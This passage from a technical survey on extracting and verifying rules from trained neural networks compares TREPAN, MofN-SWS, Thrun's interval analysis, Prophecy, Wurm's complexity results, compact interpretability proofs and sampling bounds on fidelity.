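| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 87.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were less accurate than the networks but more accurate than trees learned without a network. Their advantage over those trees was statistically significant on every problem except promoters. This supports Craven's argument for extracting rules from a network even when one only wants good rules, at least on problems where the network is more accurate than such trees.

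TREPAN's trees were also small, although one of its M-of-N tests can contain several conditions. On protein coding, its tree had 10 tests with 36 conditions, while C4.5's had 155 tests. On the other problems, TREPAN's trees had about 9 to 12 tests and C4.5's had about 11 to 20. Counted by conditions, TREPAN's trees were slightly longer than C4.5's on heart disease (20.8 against 17.5), about the same length on voting (20.8 against 20.1), and twice as long on promoters (23.8 against 11.2). Only TREPAN was limited to 15 tests, so the protein-coding comparison does not show how accurate C4.5 would have been at the same size.

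Protein coding is also the problem where invented inputs probably mattered least. Each run had about 15,000 training examples, so TREPAN would have needed to invent inputs only for branches that fewer than the minimum of 1,000 examples reached. Its advantage there must come mostly from using the network's answers as labels. For the heart data, only about 270 examples were available, so TREPAN had to invent at least 700 of the 1,000 inputs even for the first test.

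On promoters, the trees repeated only about 40% of the networks' errors, although their fidelity of 85.7% was only moderately lower than the others. The trees and networks disagreed on 14.3% of the test sequences, and since there are only two answers, exactly one of them was right each time. The networks were right 3.0 percentage points more often overall, so they alone were right on about 8.7% of the sequences, and the trees alone on about 5.7%. The networks were wrong on 9.4% in total, so the trees were right on about 60% of the sequences that the networks got wrong.

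By the same calculation, the trees repeated about 58% of the errors on protein coding, 83% on voting and 90% on heart disease. Someone looking for a network's faults could learn a lot from the heart-disease trees and much less from the promoter trees. MofN's rules repeated an even smaller share of the errors on promoters.

### TREPAN against a weight-based method

Craven's thesis makes a more direct comparison by applying TREPAN and MofN-SWS to the same networks. MofN-SWS encourages the weights to form clusters during training and then turns the clusters into M-of-N rules, a combination introduced in Craven and Shavlik's *Learning Symbolic Rules Using Artificial Neural Networks*. TREPAN's trees had slightly higher fidelity than the MofN-SWS rules on both the promoter and the NETtalk data.

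Having the weights was therefore no advantage here. This may be because MofN-SWS alters the network before extracting the rules, whereas TREPAN chooses every test to match the network's answers, and fidelity measures that match. However, the difference was small, and the comparison covered only two problems.

MofN-SWS lost 3.2 points of accuracy relative to its networks on promoters, about the same as the 3.0 points lost by the 1995 TREPAN trees, which described different networks.

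TREPAN's trees are easier to read than the long rules MofN-SWS extracted for NETtalk, because the trees refer only to input features instead of unnamed hidden units, and because the user sets their maximum size.

### One method for any kind of model

The main argument for queries is that they work with any architecture and any training method. Craven and Shavlik point out that TREPAN could describe a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no weights and decides by comparing each new case with stored examples. In his thesis, Craven applied TREPAN to groups of networks that decide together and to two networks that other researchers had built, one that predicted exchange rates and one that had learned to control elevators by trial and error.

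He also objects in principle to methods that need special training. A network with a special cost function or architecture will probably learn something different from an ordinary one. If the ordinary network predicts best, extracting readable rules from the special network avoids the problem of explaining the ordinary one. This is a convincing criticism of KBANN, MofN-SWS and, more recently, weight-sparse transformers as ways to explain an existing model. It doesn't apply to exact conversion, which accepts any ReLU network as it is.

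The number of queries hardly depends on the network's structure. A tree with 15 tests has at most 31 nodes, counting the leaves, so with a minimum of 1,000 inputs per node, TREPAN has to generate at most 31,000 inputs, whatever the size of the network. A larger network does take longer to answer each query. The running time of EC-DT, by contrast, roughly doubles with each added hidden unit.

A tree also gives an answer for every input. Methods that collect separate rules must track which inputs no rule covers yet, which gets harder as rules accumulate. With a tree, one only needs to find the leaves that give poor answers, and TREPAN's score identifies these directly.

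These are strong arguments that the extraction can be run on any model, but they don't guarantee a good result. Craven and Shavlik claimed that TREPAN "scales well to large networks", yet the networks in their experiments had a single hidden layer with at most 40 units. A small tree can describe a huge network well if the network has learned something simple. Otherwise its fidelity will be low, as PedC5.0's was on the 26 letters. For text or images, the choice of what the tests refer to also matters, because a rule about the brightness of one pixel is easy to extract but is rarely informative.

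Pedagogical methods are more general, but they make up just under half of the 132 extraction methods that Ciatto and colleagues reviewed. The rest use the internal structure of a particular kind of model. Some of these are designed for support vector machines or collections of decision trees rather than neural networks, so not all of them read a network's weights. Ciatto and colleagues found the papers they reviewed partly by searching for "neural networks" and "support vector machines", which may have favoured methods designed for one type of model.

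Most of the reviewed methods describe classifiers and produce rules whose conditions each test a single feature. Only 27 of the 132 methods came with working software, and only 10 of those were reusable libraries. So even when a method could in principle be applied to any model, someone would often have to write the program first.

The basic approach is still in use, for example in Alsowail and colleagues' pipeline of July 2026. Its full set of rules for breast cancer was five points less accurate than the network. TREPAN's gaps in 1995 were 1.4 to 3.0 points, but it was tested on different data and networks, so the comparison doesn't establish that the older method is better.

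### Invented inputs may be unrealistic

If the inputs include combinations that never occur, the network's answers to them may be arbitrary, since nothing in its training determined those answers. A tree with only 15 tests may then use some of them on these combinations. This could partly explain why the TREPAN variant that created no new examples did best in the comparison that González and colleagues cite.

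TREPAN's feature models only partly address this because they miss many of the connections between features. Craven offers a better solution for problems where real inputs are plentiful but correct answers are scarce, which is to use the real inputs as queries. For example, biologists have large amounts of DNA whose function they don't know, and a robot can record any number of sensor readings. Such data can't train a classifier without labels, but they are ideal queries because the network supplies the labels. For some problems, such as controlling elevators, a simulator can produce realistic inputs.

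Unrealistic inputs can also help show which features a network uses. In the earlier example, two features always agree in the training data. If the network uses only the second, a tree learned from real data might still test the first, because that test works just as well. An invented input in which the two features differ reveals which one the network uses. Realistic inputs are better for predicting the network's answers in normal operation, but including some impossible ones helps when the purpose is to find out what the network responds to.

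Craven writes that sampling evenly from all possible inputs is reasonable if one wants the same fidelity everywhere. He preferred to concentrate on common inputs because he doubted that a short tree could describe a network well everywhere. That suits a doctor who will use the tree on ordinary patients, but a safety engineer may care most about the rare cases that this sampling underrepresents.

### The rules may not resemble the network's computation

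Two networks can compute the same answers in different ways. In Zilke's network for XOR, one hidden unit detects when both inputs are true and the other detects when neither is. Another network could have one unit for "at least one is true" and one for "both are true", and output "yes" when the first unit is on and the second is off. Both networks compute XOR, so the same queries produce the same rules for both, and these rules cannot describe how either network reaches its answer.

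Someone who only wants to know what the network will answer doesn't need rules that describe its hidden units. A bank that has to tell customers which applications its network rejects, for example, needs rules about income and debts. Defenders of queries can add that unit-by-unit rules often don't clearly explain the computation anyway, because a large network spreads each concept over many units.

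These replies are weaker when the aim is to explain or predict an error. Gao and colleagues predicted their model's bracket errors from how an attention head averages. A query-based method could have found these errors only if its inputs happened to include long nested lists. Even then, it would have shown when the errors occur but not that averaging causes them.

### Different samples can give different trees

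TREPAN draws its inputs at random and chooses one test at a time, so a slightly different sample can change an early test and everything below it. Craven's unit shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that the tree may use only single-feature tests, and only two of them. After x1, the tests on x2, x3 and x5 have exactly the same information gain when all inputs are equally common, so chance decides between three rules:

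- if x1 and x2, then on
- if x1 and x3, then on
- if x1 and not x5, then on

With "otherwise off" added, each rule agrees with the unit on 28 of the 32 inputs, a fidelity of 87.5%. Someone who sees only the first rule will conclude that x3 and x5 don't matter.

A method that uses only the weights gives the same rules every time, but many methods that look inside the network don't. MofN's rules depend partly on the training examples, and the number of rules DeepRED extracts can vary enormously.

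Larger samples help when one test is really better than another, and each new input takes only one run of the network, but a larger sample cannot break an exact tie. An M-of-N test such as "at least 2 of {x2, x3, not x5}" resolves the tie by including all three conditions. Another option is to repeat the extraction with new inputs and compare the trees. For Craven's unit, x1 would be in every two-test tree, while x2, x3 and x5 would each appear in only some of them, which would suggest that the unit depends on all three.

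## What access to the weights can prove

A query shows the network's output for only one input, but someone who has the weights can sometimes prove a rule without trying any of the inputs it covers. For a single unit with yes/no inputs, they can do this by checking the sufficiency condition, which takes only addition. The proof is harder for a network with hidden layers, because they also have to work out which activations the hidden units can have when the rule's conditions hold.

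### Proving a rule by refuting its denial

Validity interval analysis gives each unit an interval that its activation must lie in. For a sigmoid unit about which one knows nothing, the interval runs from 0 to 1. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, tests a rule such as "if the inputs lie in these ranges, then yes" as follows:

1. Set the intervals of the input units to the ranges in the rule.
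2. Assume that the rule is false, by giving the output unit the interval that means "no".
3. Go forwards through the layers. Use the intervals of each layer to find the lowest and highest activation that each unit in the next layer can have, and narrow its interval accordingly.
4. Go backwards, using the intervals of each layer to narrow those of the layer before.
5. Repeat both phases. If an interval becomes empty, no input can meet the rule's conditions and still get the answer "no", so the rule holds. If the intervals stop narrowing first, there is no proof.

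Linear programming narrows the ranges by finding the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. A sigmoid is not linear, but it always rises, so each range of activations corresponds to one range of weighted sums. For instance, an activation between 0.5 and 0.9 means that the sum is between 0 and 2.2 above the threshold.

The output unit described earlier has a threshold of 3 and weights of 4 and 4 from two sigmoid units. If a rule's conditions guarantee an activation of at least 0.9 for one of these hidden units, that unit contributes at least 3.6 and the other contributes at least 0, so the answer is "yes". Thrun's procedure proves this by assuming that the answer is "no", which requires a weighted sum of at most 3. The first unit's activation can then be at most 0.75, even if the second's is 0. Its interval would have to start at 0.9 and end at 0.75, which is impossible,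 so the rule holds. The proof uses the real activations, so it avoids the error of treating 0.6 as fully on.

Some proofs take several rounds. Suppose that the two hidden units share one input s, which lies between −2 and 2, and that their activations are sigmoid(s) and sigmoid(−s). These always add up to 1, so the weighted sum is always 4 and the answer is always "yes". Going forwards once does not prove this, because each activation can be as low as 0.12, and two activations of 0.12 would give a sum of only 0.95. Adding the denial and going back and forth does:

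| Round | Lowest possible activation of each unit | Highest the denial allows | What this requires of s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.63 | between −0.54 and 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.38 | at most −0.49 and at least 0.49 |

No number satisfies the last requirement, so the answer is "yes" for every s in the range.

### True rules that the method misses

The method only ever discards activations that are impossible, so its proofs are correct. But if it finds no proof, the rule may still be true. Consider a network with inputs x1 and x2 between 0 and 1, and three ReLU units:

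h1 = ReLU(x1)

h2 = ReLU(x2)

h3 = ReLU(2 − x1 − x2)

The answer is "yes" if h1 + h2 + h3 > 1. The three activations always add up to 2, so the answer is always "yes". The denial requires them to add up to at most 1, which lowers the upper limit of h3 from 2 to 1. The narrowing then stops, and the intervals still allow each activation to be anything from 0 to 1. Three activations of 0 would satisfy the denial, but no input produces them, because h1 and h2 are both 0 only if x1 and x2 are 0, and h3 is then 2. The intervals can't rule this case out because they limit each activation separately and leave out how the activations depend on each other.

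Thrun attributes such failures to the linear programming, which is "overly careful" because it handles one layer of weights at a time. One remedy is to divide the inputs into smaller regions. Halving the ranges of x1 and x2 gives four regions, and the method proves the rule for each. With 30 inputs, halving every range would give about a billion regions.

Thrun describes two ways to find rules worth testing. One starts with very general rules, such as "everything is yes", and splits any that cannot be proved. The other starts with a single example and widens the ranges a little at a time, as long as the proof still succeeds.

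He tried the widening method on a network that had learned how the angles of a robot arm's five joints determine the position of its tip. An arrangement of the joints is unsafe if the arm would hit the table. One of the resulting rules calls an arrangement safe if the second joint is at most 90.5° and the third at most 27.3°. The method had started with an upper and a lower limit for each joint and found that it could drop eight of the ten. This rule alone covers 17.1% of all arrangements, but most rules cover far less:

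| Rules extracted | Average coverage of one rule | Coverage of all of them together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% |
| First 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% |
| First 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% |
| First 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% |

(Thrun also writes that 11 rules cover, on average, more than half of the arrangements, which does not fit these figures.) The rules overlap a lot, since 10,000 rules of average size add up to 33 times the size of the space. They will never cover all of it, because each rule is a box and the boundary between safe and unsafe is curved. The gaps are concentrated near this boundary, where an operator most needs to know what the network will output.

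### Sound rules for any network, complete ones for some

Thrun's robot-arm rules are sound but incomplete. In *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001) prove which of these properties, soundness or completeness, their method has. The method partially orders the possible inputs, so that the network's answer to one input can determine its answers to others.

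For example, unit A from the earlier examples, in its rewritten form, has four conditions of equal positive weight: B, C, D and "not E". Making another condition true can only raise the sum. If the unit is off when only B and C hold, it must also be off when only one of them holds or neither does, so testing one input proves what the output is for four. This proof depends on knowing the signs of the weights.

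Garcez and colleagues prove that their extraction method is sound and complete for a class of networks they call "regular". Other networks always contain regular subnetworks, so the method extracts rules from each subnetwork and combines them. They prove that the combined rules are still sound, but their earlier technical report, *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks* (D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay, 1998), adds that they had to give up completeness.

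Combining rules soundly can leave gaps. Suppose the rules for a hidden unit guarantee only that its activation is above 0.5. In the output unit with weights of 4 and 4, this guarantees a contribution of only 2, which is less than the threshold of 3. A sound method therefore cannot derive "yes" from these rules, even though the network answers "yes" whenever the activation is above 0.75.

In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) use "soundness" for the average disagreement between a rule and a unit on a set of test inputs, which is a measure of fidelity, not a proof. Their method looks for the M-of-N rule that best balances this error against complexity. As in template matching, it considers only rules about the N inputs with the largest weights. They note that this finds the best rule if the inputs can take every combination of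 values, but not necessarily if the inputs are correlated, as they often are in practice.

For one unit in an image classifier, a "5 of 13" rule had an error of 0.025% and a "3 of 4" rule had an error of 0.043%. Deeper in the networks studied, extraction often produced no rule that was both simple and accurate. If every short rule is false, access to the weights cannot help anyone prove one.

### How hard it is to check a rule

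Researchers have studied the difficulty of rule extraction since at least 1996, when Golea published *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying*. In a September 2025 preprint, *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Adrian Wurm proves that the narrower task of checking a given rule is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks.

A yes/no problem is in co-NP if every "no" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Here the problem is whether a rule holds, and an exception shows that it doesn't. Because the inputs are real numbers, an exception could be awkward to write down, so Wurm's certificate instead lists which units are on and which of the rule's linear conditions hold. With these fixed, everything else is linear, so a computer can quickly determine whether a matching exception exists.

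"Complete" means the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP. No known algorithm solves all of these problems quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

To prove completeness, Wurm shows that a fast rule checker would also solve 3SAT, a standard hard problem. It asks whether a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", with three conditions each, can all be true at once. Let f be a function that leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged and cuts off anything outside that range. A few ReLU units can compute it. The construction then has three steps:

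1. For each variable, create an input x, a unit with activation f(2x − 1) for the plain condition and a unit with activation f(1 − 2x) for its negation. At most one of the two is above 0.
2. For each clause, add up the activations of its three conditions and apply f. The result can be 1 only if at least one of the conditions is above 0.
3. Add up the results for all q clauses, subtract q − 1 and apply ReLU. The output is 1 if every clause gives 1, and lower otherwise.

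The rule "if every input is between 0 and 1, then the output is below 1" is true exactly when no assignment satisfies all the clauses. For example, if the clauses are "p or q or r" and "not p or not q or r", setting p to 1 and the others to 0 makes both clauses give 1. The output is then 2 − 1 = 1, so the rule is false. Allowing fractional inputs does not change when the rule is true, because rounding every input above one half to 1 and the rest to 0 keeps every satisfied clause satisfied.

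The rule in this construction is very simple, so the difficulty comes entirely from the network. The output reaches 1 somewhere in the input range if the clauses can all be true at once, and is 0 throughout the range if they cannot, so the difficulty isn't in distinguishing nearly equal outputs.

Wurm obtains the same result for M-of-N rules, rules with oblique conditions, and monotonicity rules, such as the rule that a higher income never turns an approved loan into a rejected one. Checking a monotonicity rule involves putting two copies of the network side by side and comparing their answers for two applicants. Restricting the network to step units with weights of −1, 0 or 1 does not make the problem easier in the worst case.

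These results imply that a method that is always correct and always fast must leave some true rules unproved, unless all co-NP problems can be solved quickly. Thrun's method is one example, and it can miss true rules even in the three-unit network above. Checking may still be fast for some networks.

Thrun's method verified extracted rules in 1995, and he suggested using it to check rules produced by a decision-tree learner. Garcez and colleagues also proved their extraction method sound. Wurm is therefore mistaken when he writes that, to his knowledge, nobody had attempted to verify extracted rules before. His preprint does add a precise classification of how hard the checking is.

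### What a finite list of rules can determine

Proving each rule in a list doesn't establish that the list describes the whole network. Wurm considers rules whose conditions refer only to the inputs and whose conclusions refer only to the output, such as "if x is between 0 and 1, then the output is between 0 and 1". He proves that no finite list of such rules can single out a ReLU network's function unless the function is constant. The list always allows a different one:

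1. If the function is not constant, there is a small box of inputs in which the output changes at a constant rate. One can choose the box so that each rule's conditions hold either everywhere in it or nowhere.
2. Before calculating the output, shift every input in the box slightly to one side. The shift shrinks to nothing at the edges of the box, so the function has no jumps.
3. Every new output is one that the original network already gave somewhere in the same box, so all the rules still hold.
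4. The function is nevertheless different, and another ReLU network can compute it.

Suppose a network returns its input x. The altered version could return 0.75 when x is 0.5 and still satisfy the rule about outputs between 0 and 1. A further rule such as "if x is between 0.5 and 0.6, then the output is between 0.5 and 0.6" would exclude this version, but the same kind of change is still possible inside the narrower range.

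Wurm's theorem doesn't contradict the exact rules for yes/no answers described earlier. In the network that answers "yes" if h1 − h2 > 0.5, the rules determine exactly when the difference exceeds 0.5, but not by how much. Once a cutoff turns the number into a class, the answer is constant within each region, so the first step of Wurm's argument no longer works. His theorem also doesn't cover rules that give the output as a formula. Aytekin's table for the squaring network, with entries such as "if x is above 1, the output is 3.47x − 2.83", is finite and determines the function completely.

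If the inputs are also yes/no, an exact list of rules always exists. Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler construct it in *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks* by running every possible input and writing a rule for each one that switches an output on. This takes exponential time, and the resulting list is highly redundant. They prove that if switching on an input never switches off an output, rules without negation are enough and removing all redundancy always leads to the same list. Any two exact methods must then agree once their rules are fully simplified. If the rules need negation, there may be several equally good lists.

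### Proposing rules from data and proving them with a solver

Searching for provable rules from scratch is slow. A faster way is to learn candidate rules from recorded activations and then try to prove them. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe a tool that does this, based on a method first presented in 2019:

1. Record the activations in one layer, either as numbers or as on/off values, and train a decision tree to predict a chosen property of the output from them.
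2. Turn each path that makes no errors on the training data into a rule, and test the rules on new data.
3. For a given answer, take the rule that covers the most training examples and pass it to Marabou, a solver that searches for an exception.

The last step, like Thrun's method, assumes that the rule is false and looks for a counterexample. If the rule concludes "5" in a digit classifier, the solver searches for an input that meets the rule's conditions but for which the network scores another digit above "5". It runs this search for each of the other nine digits. If it shows that no such input exists for any of them, it has proved the rule.

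Gopinath and colleagues tried this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits and ends in a layer of 32 units and a layer of ten. A rule with 12 conditions on the layer of ten covered 81% of the training images that the network correctly classified as 5, and the solver proved the rule in 15 seconds. The solver only partly proved a rule for the digit 2, which had 15 on/off conditions on the layer of 32. It ruled out six of the other digits but ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3, after 20 minutes in total.

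The successful proof is less impressive than it looks. The layer of ten appears to hold the network's final scores, one for each digit. The rule requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and sets upper limits for the others. Eight of these limits are below 1,800, so comparing the numbers is enough to exclude those digits. The solver is needed only for 9, because its limit of 2,664 is above the minimum for 5.

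Prophecy's proof can also cover fewer inputs than the rule it prints. Prophecy restricts the solver to the range of values that each pixel, and each unit in the layer, takes among the training images that satisfy the rule. A new image could satisfy the rule but fall outside these ranges, for example because of a grey mark in a corner that was black in all those training images. If the proof fails, Prophecy fixes the layer's activations at their values for one image and tries again. If that fails too, it also fixes the pixels. This last attempt always succeeds, because it covers only an image whose answer is already known. Anyone who relies on such a proof therefore has to check which attempt succeeded.

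Rules about a layer can also split a long proof into shorter ones. To prove that condition A on the inputs leads to answer B, one can prove that A leads to a pattern in a middle layer and that this pattern leads to B. The first proof needs only the earlier part of the network, and the second can be reused for other conditions. Prophecy can also look for a small set of pixels that is enough to guarantee the pattern. It starts with all the pixels of one image and drops pixels as long as the solver can still prove that the pattern follows.

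Gopinath and colleagues extracted rules from a much larger model but reported no proofs. The model was a version of CLIP, which matches images with captions, and the rules were meant to predict whether it would correctly tell cars from trucks. One rule covered 277 of the correctly classified training images and none of the misclassified ones, but on new images its precision was 67% and its recall was 69%. These percentages imply that the rule covered 69 of the 100 correctly classified test images and 34 of the 49 misclassified ones, or 69% of each group, so it did not help tell them apart.

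These figures do not support the claim by Gopinath and colleagues that such rules show potential in capturing the logic behind the model's behaviour. With 263,168 activations for each image and only about 350 training images, a decision tree can easily find a chance pattern. A proof for a model of this size also seems unlikely, given the solver's difficulties with the small digit network.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

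Understanding how a network works can shorten a proof about its performance. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) tests this idea on small transformers with one attention layer and no MLP layers, whose task is to return the largest of K numbers. The aim is to prove a lower bound on the share of inputs a transformer gets right.

Without any understanding, one can run every possible input. Four numbers between 0 and 63 can form about 16.8 million sequences. Now suppose someone has found that the attention head looks mainly at the largest number and copies it. A simplified proof, which ignores the numbers' positions and the current number's direct effect on the output, could then go as follows:

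1. Calculate the attention score for every pair of a current number and a number it can attend to. Suppose that a larger number always scores at least 3 points more than a smaller one. The largest of four different numbers then gets at least e³/(e³ + 3), or 87%, of the attention.
2. Calculate how copying each number affects each possible answer. Suppose that copying a number puts the matching answer at least 10 points ahead of every other answer, and that copying a smaller number puts a wrong answer at most 12 points ahead of the right one.
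3. Combine the worst cases. The right answer leads by at least 0.87 × 10 − 0.13 × 12, or about 7 points, so the transformer is right for all such sequences.

The calculation uses 4,096 attention scores and 4,096 copying effects instead of 16.8 million runs of the model. The explanation determines what to calculate, but all the numbers come from the weights, so a wrong explanation can't produce a false proof. If the head did not favour the largest number, the calculation would fail to guarantee the right answer.

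Real weights separate the scores less clearly. If 41 scores only 0.1 points more than 40, then in a sequence of one 41 and three 40s, 41 gets just 27% of the attention, and the worst-case lead is negative. The transformer may still be right, but the proof has to count the sequence as a possible error. So a coarse argument can be quick but give a weak bound.

Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding shortens proofs. They also suggest using the strength of the bound to judge how faithful an explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this use of the method and cites Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) as further work on it. But a weak bound is hard to interpret, because worst-case assumptions can weaken the bound even when the explanation is correct.

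These assumptions are the main obstacle. An explanation accounts for most of what the weights do but leaves small errors that have no known pattern. The proof has to assume the worst case for each error, and the worst cases add up even if they could never occur together. Thrun's intervals have the same weakness. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with the typical case, but the result would no longer be a proof.

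They also report that they could not do much to shorten the part of the proof about copying, and that the proofs led to no fundamentally new insights into the transformers. They left larger models, including those with MLP layers, to future work.

### What the proofs do not cover

A proof from the weights shows what the network will answer, but that answer may be wrong. Thrun's rule for the robot arm guarantees that the network classifies certain joint angles as safe. If the network is wrong about the position of the arm's tip, the arm can still hit the table. Prophecy learned its digit rules from images that the network had classified correctly, but the solver could prove only that the network answers "5", not that someone wrote a 5.

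Proving that a network's answers are right requires a formal definition of the right answer. Gross and colleagues could prove bounds on accuracy because their network's task, finding the largest of four numbers, has such a definition. There is no formal definition of a handwritten digit or a tumour, so researchers still have to measure accuracy on examples that people have labelled.

The proofs don't establish what a unit means either. Suppose someone proves that the promoter network outputs "promoter" whenever the activation of its "minus35" unit is above 0.9. If training has changed what the unit responds to, the proof is still valid, but a biologist who trusts the unit's name will draw the wrong conclusion. Translating the condition into nucleotides would avoid the problem.

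## What queries can guarantee

Someone who can only query a network cannot prove that a rule holds for inputs they haven't tried, unless they know something else about the network. But they can put an upper limit on how often the rules and the network disagree, with a stated confidence. The limit comes from elementary probability and applies to a network of any size.

### Agreement on a random sample

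Suppose the rules and the network disagree on at least a share e of inputs. One random input then shows agreement with a probability of at most 1 − e, and n independent inputs all show agreement with a probability of at most (1 − e)^n. To keep this probability at or below d, one needs an n for which

(1 − e)^n ≤ d

If e and d are both 0.05, n is 59, because 0.95^58 is 0.051 and 0.95^59 is 0.048. So if the rules and the network agree on 59 random inputs, one can say with 95% confidence that they disagree on less than 5% of all inputs. Other limits need these sample sizes:

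| Disagreement below | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Raising the confidence level takes few additional inputs, but making the limit ten times as strict takes about ten times as many inputs in total. The formula doesn't include the number of units or features.

The 95% applies to the test, not to any particular rule set that passes it. A rule set that disagrees with the network on at least 5% of inputs will pass at most one time in 20. Someone who tests only such rule sets could still see a few pass.

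Extracted rules seldom agree with a network on every input in a sample. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* (2025) uses a formula that allows for some disagreements:

n = ln(1/d) / (2g²), rounded up

If the rules match the network on at least a fraction p of n random inputs, their fidelity is at least p − g, with confidence 1 − d. Setting both d and g to 0.05 requires 600 inputs, so 570 matches (95%) would support a fidelity of at least 90%. Halving g requires about four times as many inputs.

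### Which inputs, and which rules

The guarantee applies only to the distribution the sample came from. Suppose a tree disagrees with the network on every patient over 90 and on no one else. If 1% of a hospital's patients are over 90, the tree's fidelity there is 99%, and it passes the 59-input test 55% of the time. In a nursing home where a third of the patients are over 90, its fidelity is only 67%.

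TREPAN's invented inputs raise the same problem, because agreement on them limits disagreement only on inputs drawn from the same distribution. Craven acknowledges that the formal guarantees hold only if the sample comes from the true distribution. On his "telephone" problem, TREPAN's fidelity on test examples was 89.3% with invented inputs and over 95% without them. He thinks this is probably because the feature models missed many strong connections between the features.

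The rules must also be fixed before the test. If someone extracts 100 rule sets that each disagree with the network on 5% of inputs, about five of them will pass a 59-input test by luck, so passing does not show that the chosen set is more accurate than that. Dividing d by the number of candidates corrects for this. With 100 candidates, the test then needs 149 inputs instead of 59.

### An exception for one pattern

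Suppose a network has 20 yes/no inputs and follows a set of rules for every combination except one. There are 1,048,576 combinations, so the rules have a fidelity of 99.9999%. If someone runs a million queries drawn uniformly at random, the chance that all of them miss the exception is

(1 − 1/1,048,576)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.39

Reading the weights may reveal the exceptional pattern immediately. For example, the pattern might have 12 inputs true and eight false, and one hidden unit might detect it with weights of 1 from the 12, −1 from the eight and a threshold of 11.5. The unit's weighted sum is 12 for this pattern and at most 11 for any other, so the sufficiency condition gives exactly one rule, which specifies all 20 inputs. If a network instead spreads the detection over many units, the weights still determine the exception, but finding it could be very hard.

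Choosing queries more cleverly does not help if each query concerns a single input. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, proves this by imagining an opponent who answers "no, not this one" while at least two patterns remain. Each answer eliminates one pattern, so in the worst case a method needs 2^n − 1 queries for n inputs. Queries about groups of inputs would be far more powerful. One could ask whether the network follows the rules for every input with x1 true, then keep splitting the half that contains the exception, and find it in 20 steps. But, as with subset queries, a black box can't answer these directly.

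An exception this rare hardly affects how well the rules predict the network's answers to ordinary inputs, but it matters a great deal if the one wrong answer is dangerous or if somebody who knows the pattern chooses the inputs.

### When one can try every input

The million random queries can miss the exception because many of them are repeats, so they cover only about 61% of the combinations. Testing each combination once takes only 48,576 more queries than the random test and cannot miss the exception. If the rules agree with the network on every combination, that proves the two are equivalent, without any need to read the weights.

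How far this goes depends on the number of inputs. The times below assume a million queries per second:

| Inputs | Combinations | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 yes/no | 16 | almost none |
| 20 yes/no | about 1 million | 1 second |
| 40 yes/no | about 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 57 DNA positions | about 2 × 10^34 | about 7 × 10^20 years |

Unit A and the MONKS problems, which have 432 possible inputs, are small enough to query on every input. The promoter network is too large, and a network with continuous inputs can be queried this way only if one first limits those inputs to a fixed list of values.

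### Learning from counterexamples

A learner could get exact rules much faster if it could submit a complete hypothesis and be told either that it is correct or that it fails on a specific input, called a counterexample. Angluin calls this an equivalence query. Her L* algorithm combines equivalence queries with membership queries to learn finite automata exactly. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states, some of which mean "accept".

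Take the strings of 0s and 1s that do not contain 000. A learner first asks about the empty string, "0" and "1". All three are acceptable, so it proposes an automaton with one state that accepts everything. The equivalence query returns the counterexample 000. One version of the algorithm then tries every ending of the counterexample after each string it is considering:

| String so far | Nothing more | Then 0 | Then 00 | Then 000 |
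| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (empty) | accept | accept | accept | reject |
| 0 | accept | accept | reject | reject |
| 00 | accept | reject | reject | reject |
| 000 | reject | reject | reject | reject |

The four rows differ, so the automaton needs four states. Adding a 1 to any of the first three strings gives a string with the same row as the empty string, and a string that contains 000 is rejected whatever follows. The second proposal is therefore correct.

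A network can answer the membership queries, but it has no way to answer an equivalence query. Angluin suggests replacing each equivalence query with random inputs. Any disagreement serves as the counterexample, and if there is none, the learner accepts the hypothesis. Because the learner may submit many hypotheses, the samples have to grow. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, give the size for the i-th equivalence query as

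n = (1/e)(ln(1/d) + i ln 2)

With e and d at 0.05, the first query takes 74 inputs, the tenth 199 and the hundredth 1,447. The chance of wrongly accepting a hypothesis is at most d/2 at the first query, d/4 at the second and so on, so the total is at most d however long the learning lasts. The result is approximately right with high confidence, rather than exactly right.

### What TREPAN can promise

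Craven asked whether theory of this kind could guarantee the fidelity of extracted trees. The standard criterion, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, requires a learner to produce, in polynomial time and with confidence 1 − d, a hypothesis that is wrong on at most a share e of inputs. The learner must do this for any function in a given class and any distribution of inputs. When Craven wrote in 1996, nobody knew whether this was possible for decision trees in general.

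He found several partial results:

- Bshouty had shown in 1993 that membership and equivalence queries are enough to learn any decision tree over yes/no features efficiently. Replacing the equivalence queries with random samples gives a PAC guarantee. But the algorithm returns a logic circuit instead of a tree, and its running time depends on the smallest tree that matches the network exactly. For the XOR of 20 inputs, that tree has over a million leaves.
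- Kearns and Mansour had shown that ordinary tree learners can reach any accuracy if, for every distribution of inputs, some available test does slightly better than chance. XOR fails this condition when each test concerns one input. Even where the condition holds, the result does not show that a small tree or a short running time is enough.
- An algorithm called T2 comes within e of the best possible tree with two levels of tests. Each further level multiplies the work by roughly the number of features times the number of examples, which is 57,000 for 57 features and 1,000 examples.

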